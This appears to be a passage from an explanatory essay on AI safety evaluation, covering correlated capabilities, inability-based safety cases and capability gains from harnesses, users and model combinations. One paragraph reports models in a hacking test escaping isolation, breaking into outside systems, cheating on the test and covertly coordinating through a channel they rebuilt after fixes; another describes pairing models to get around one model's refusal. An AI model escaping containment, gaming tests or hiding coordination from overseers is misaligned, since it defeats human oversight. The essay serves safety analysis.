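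The effect is larger when each capability is rare. The formula above works only for thresholds that half of systems pass. For other thresholds, we can treat each capability as the sum of a part common to all three and a part of its own. Among systems with the same common part x, the three capabilities vary independently, so the chance of passing all three thresholds is the cube of the chance of passing one. Averaging over all values of x gives

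P = ∫ φ(x) · Φ((√r · x − t) / √(1 − r))³ dx

where φ is the normal density, Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z, and t is the threshold in standard deviations above the average. *Angles of orthocentric simplices* (2025) derives a more general version. With r = 0.73, the results are:

| Share passing each threshold | Share passing all three if independent | Share passing all three if r = 0.73 |
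|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 32% |
| 90% | 73% | 82% |

When only a tenth of systems have each capability, an estimated 3.3% have all three, which is 33 times the 0.1% expected if the capabilities were independent. Assuming independence hardly matters once nearly every system has each capability. The 3.3% estimate is less certain than the 32% estimate because it depends on how well a normal distribution describes the few strongest systems.

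The 0.73 correlation comes from ordinary benchmarks, not from measurements of these three capabilities. Across the six models that Prunty and colleagues studied, planning and social cognition correlated at 0.44, though this estimate is very uncertain. If social modelling correlated at 0.44 with both planning and tool use, and planning and tool use correlated with each other at 0.73, about 26% of systems would score above the median on all three.

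### Carlsmith and Drexler on combining capabilities

Two reports written before today's agents disagree about whether developers will combine such capabilities in one system. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. They engage in agentic planning, meaning they make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. They also have strategic awareness, meaning this model accurately represents the effects of gaining or losing power over people.

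Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect these properties to occur together. He puts the most weight on the first, which is that they are useful. Running a company or a series of experiments involves choosing actions by their likely results, often with little room for trial and error, and it helps to understand what other people are doing.

The second reason is that the available techniques may produce the whole combination even when a task doesn't need it. The cheapest way to automate many tasks might be to train one planner with broad knowledge and adapt it to each. The third is that the properties could arise as by-products of making a system more sophisticated. For example, a system trained only to predict text might learn to plan internally because planning improves its predictions.

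In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people want services, such as translation or spacecraft design, and that no single service needs every competency. Developers can therefore build specialised components and connect them as needed. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) illustrates the idea with one service that supplies a model of the world, another that plans and a third that makes decisions. A service that develops other services would meet new demands, which Drexler thinks removes the practical need for one all-purpose agent.

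Drexler also considers the separate design safer, because developers can test a component on its own, limit the information it receives, and have independent systems check its work. But he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and expects people to build general agents eventually unless somebody prevents it.

Carlsmith and Drexler both accept that separate systems can plan jointly. Carlsmith imagines a company that uses one program to generate plans, a second to predict their effect on earnings, a third to predict whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth to divide them into tasks. Together, the four programs do the strategic planning of a chief executive, though none does it alone. Drexler warns that interacting services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Building capabilities in separate systems therefore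 prevents a dangerous combination only if something also stops people, or the systems themselves, from connecting those systems.

### How developers build agents now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. Nearly all of them run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A single general model typically interprets the request, plans the work and chooses the tools, and the same model can answer questions about what people believe. This fits Carlsmith's second reason well and Drexler's picture of specialised components less well. However, the index left out agents built for a single field, so it cannot show how common those are.

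The software around the models looks more like Drexler's picture. Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, and nine let customers choose among models from different companies. Tools and permissions therefore remain separate from the model, and a developer can withhold them. For example, agents built with HubSpot's business software act mainly on a company's own databases and internal tools, which limits their effect on anyone outside it. A developer can't withhold social modelling as easily, because it comes with the general model. The protocol also makes it easy for a customer to add a tool that the developer left out.

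Agents can also pool their skills. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) uses the term "patchwork AGI" for a network of agents that has general ability although no single member does. How far such networks develop depends partly on how easily agents can hand work to each other.

An incident at OpenAI shows that a combination of capabilities can arise without anyone designing it. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment, broken into systems at Hugging Face and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. By one account, models in training had begun using shared infrastructure as a channel to coordinate weeks earlier, after they were mistakenly given impossible tasks. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws, but within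 days the agents had recreated the channel, which they later used during the break-in.

These events support Drexler's warning about interacting services and Carlsmith's warning about by-products. They are weaker evidence of strategic awareness, because people had set the underlying objectives and a hacking test requires much of the behaviour that followed.

### The missing-capability argument

If a harm requires three capabilities, a system that lacks one of them should be unable to cause it. Developers can use this reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls the general form an "inability argument": the system could not cause serious harm even if it attempted to. For a single missing capability, the argument runs as follows:

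1. The harm requires capability A.
2. The system lacks A.
3. Nothing outside the system will supply A.
4. Therefore the system cannot cause the harm.

One failed test can rule out a harm that depends on many skills, but only if all three of the argument's premises are true.

The weakest capability limits a harm only if the harm can't happen without it. Models can persuade people without social modelling, so a manipulation campaign that reaches enough people might not need it, even though it looks essential. Carlsmith warns that claims of the form "humans do this task with that capability, so AI will need it too" have a poor record. For example, the self-driving cars of 2021 had little broad understanding of what was going on, though someone might have expected automated driving to require it.

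*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reviews a safety case that treats stealth as necessary for harm. The unresolved objections include that some harms may not need stealth and that an AI system might act faster than its overseers can respond.

The second premise depends on a reliable test, and *Safety Cases* (2024) sets a high standard for one. A red team first identifies strategies for causing harm and designs proxy tasks that anyone using those strategies would have to be able to do. The system must fail these tasks even after extra training on them, and developers need evidence that this training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has. The red team must also be about as good at finding harmful strategies as the system and its users are.

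Correlation between capabilities makes a failed test less convincing. Suppose a test of social modelling never passes a system that lacks the capability, but wrongly fails 20% of those that have it. If half of all systems have the capability, and it is independent of the others, a system that fails the test still has about a 17% chance of having it.

Now suppose that the three capabilities correlate at 0.73 and that a system is known to plan and use tools well. About 38% of systems pass the thresholds for both of those capabilities and 32% pass all three, so 84% of systems with the first two also have the third, social modelling. If the system fails the social modelling test, there is still slightly more than a 50% chance that it has the capability. A good planner and tool user that cannot model people would be unusual, so the test result may well be wrong. If the system also failed a second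 test with the same error rate, the chance would fall to about 18%, provided the two tests' errors are independent.

### How a deployed system can exceed its model

The third premise often fails because a deployed system includes more than a model. It also has a harness, tools, stored information and users, any of which may supply what the model lacks. Suppose that a harm requires level 3 in each of three capabilities, and take these invented levels:

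| Part | Planning | Tool use | Social modelling | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Software that corrects faulty tool calls | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Human operator | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| All three together | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No part could cause the harm alone, but the combination could. If the parts can hand work to one another without loss, the system's level in each capability is that of its best part, and the lowest of those levels limits the whole:

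system's limit = minimum over capabilities of (maximum over parts)

The true limit could be lower if the operator doesn't convey everything they understand to the model, or higher if the parts correct one another's mistakes.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of capability gains that don't come from changing the model itself. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw. A model with 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as o3-mini when it used more computation on each answer. Governments could also connect a model to classified data or special equipment that its developer didn't have when testing it.

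A second model can supply a capability that the first lacks. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested models on producing deliberately insecure code. The pair with the largest gain succeeded in 43% of cases, although neither model exceeded about 3% alone. The model with the skill refused the task, while its partner complied but wasn't capable enough. The gain was smaller for another open model, which succeeded in about 25% of cases alone and at most 31% with a partner. GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact rates are less certain than the large gap for the best pair.

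People can also supply capabilities that a model lacks. CSIS's analysis describes a person's skills and resources as rungs on a ladder, with AI adding some of the missing ones. It cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. But in a trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed multi-stage laboratory work. A lack of practical laboratory skill may therefore still hold back a novice but not a trained biologist, so how dangerous a model is could depend on who uses it.

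Testing the underlying model is necessary but not sufficient, even if the model still determines what is possible. Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the best-known demonstrations used leading or nearly leading models, and that most products built on such models do not extend what the models can do. But they argue that cheap improvements let more people get close to the upper limit, even if that limit stays where it is.

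Developers have published little safety testing of agents that combine several capabilities. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, only four had a system card, a developer's report on tests and risks, for the agent itself. Twenty-five had no published results from internal safety tests, though some of their developers may have tested them privately. Responsibility is also divided between companies that sell agent-building software, which cannot foresee every use, and their customers, who cannot inspect the model inside.

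No developer can test every possible deployment. Goemans and colleagues note that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. This makes testing manageable, because testers can choose a few realistic combinations of user, tools and budget instead of searching for the model's absolute limit.

### When one test is enough

A single direct test can rule out a harm if the harm requires the tested capability, the system fails by a wide margin despite serious efforts to help it succeed, and the planned deployment offers no substitute for that capability. The test can also be of the software around the model. If an agent can cause a particular harm only by sending messages outside a company, and the software reliably blocks them, testing the block may be enough. This holds only while the company controls the whole system, so it doesn't apply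 to a model that anyone can download and connect to other software.

A single test may also be enough to justify concern. If the likely users already have all but one of the required capabilities, how much danger the model adds depends largely on how good it is at the remaining one. For example, a direct test of hacking skill is very informative if attackers already have targets, money and a motive.

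Tests need tasks that combine capabilities when strength in one can compensate for weakness in another, when the system is close to a threshold, or when success depends on using them together. An agent could pass separate tests of planning and social modelling but fail to change its plan when a target's beliefs change. It could also fail the social modelling test but still succeed by trying many approaches. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that testing parts separately can miss behaviour that comes from combining them.

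A test that combines several capabilities can use a harmless task. Shevlane and colleagues describe Make-me-say, a game in which a model must lead an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. The model has to steer the conversation while keeping track of what the other person suspects. To study a longer campaign, testers could have an agent pursue a harmless goal with simulated targets over many sessions. They could give the agent a ready-made plan, or an accurate description of each target's beliefs, to find out which capability was limiting it. If the limit was social modelling, an operator who knows the targets could remove it.

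### What should trigger a new test

A conclusion about a deployed system can become outdated even if the model stays the same. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing again before launching an update that could increase risk, such as further training or access to new tools. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public benchmarks and software sites for new ways to improve existing models. Jones and colleagues note that the release of any new model could create a risk by complementing an older one.

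| Change | What it could supply |
|---|---|
| New tools, memory or permissions | Information or actions the tested system lacked |
| Further training | New skills or knowledge |
| A better harness or more computation per answer | Better performance from the same model |
| Different users or restricted data | Expertise, materials or an audience |
| Another model's release | A capability that the first model lacks, or willingness to do what it refuses |

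Developers could record which missing capability each safety conclusion relies on and how far the system fell short, then retest when a change could plausibly close that gap. Repeating every test after every change would be impractical, especially because new models appear so often. If a company considers an agent safe because it models people badly, it would have reason to retest the agent after giving it detailed profiles of its users, but not after giving it a calculator.
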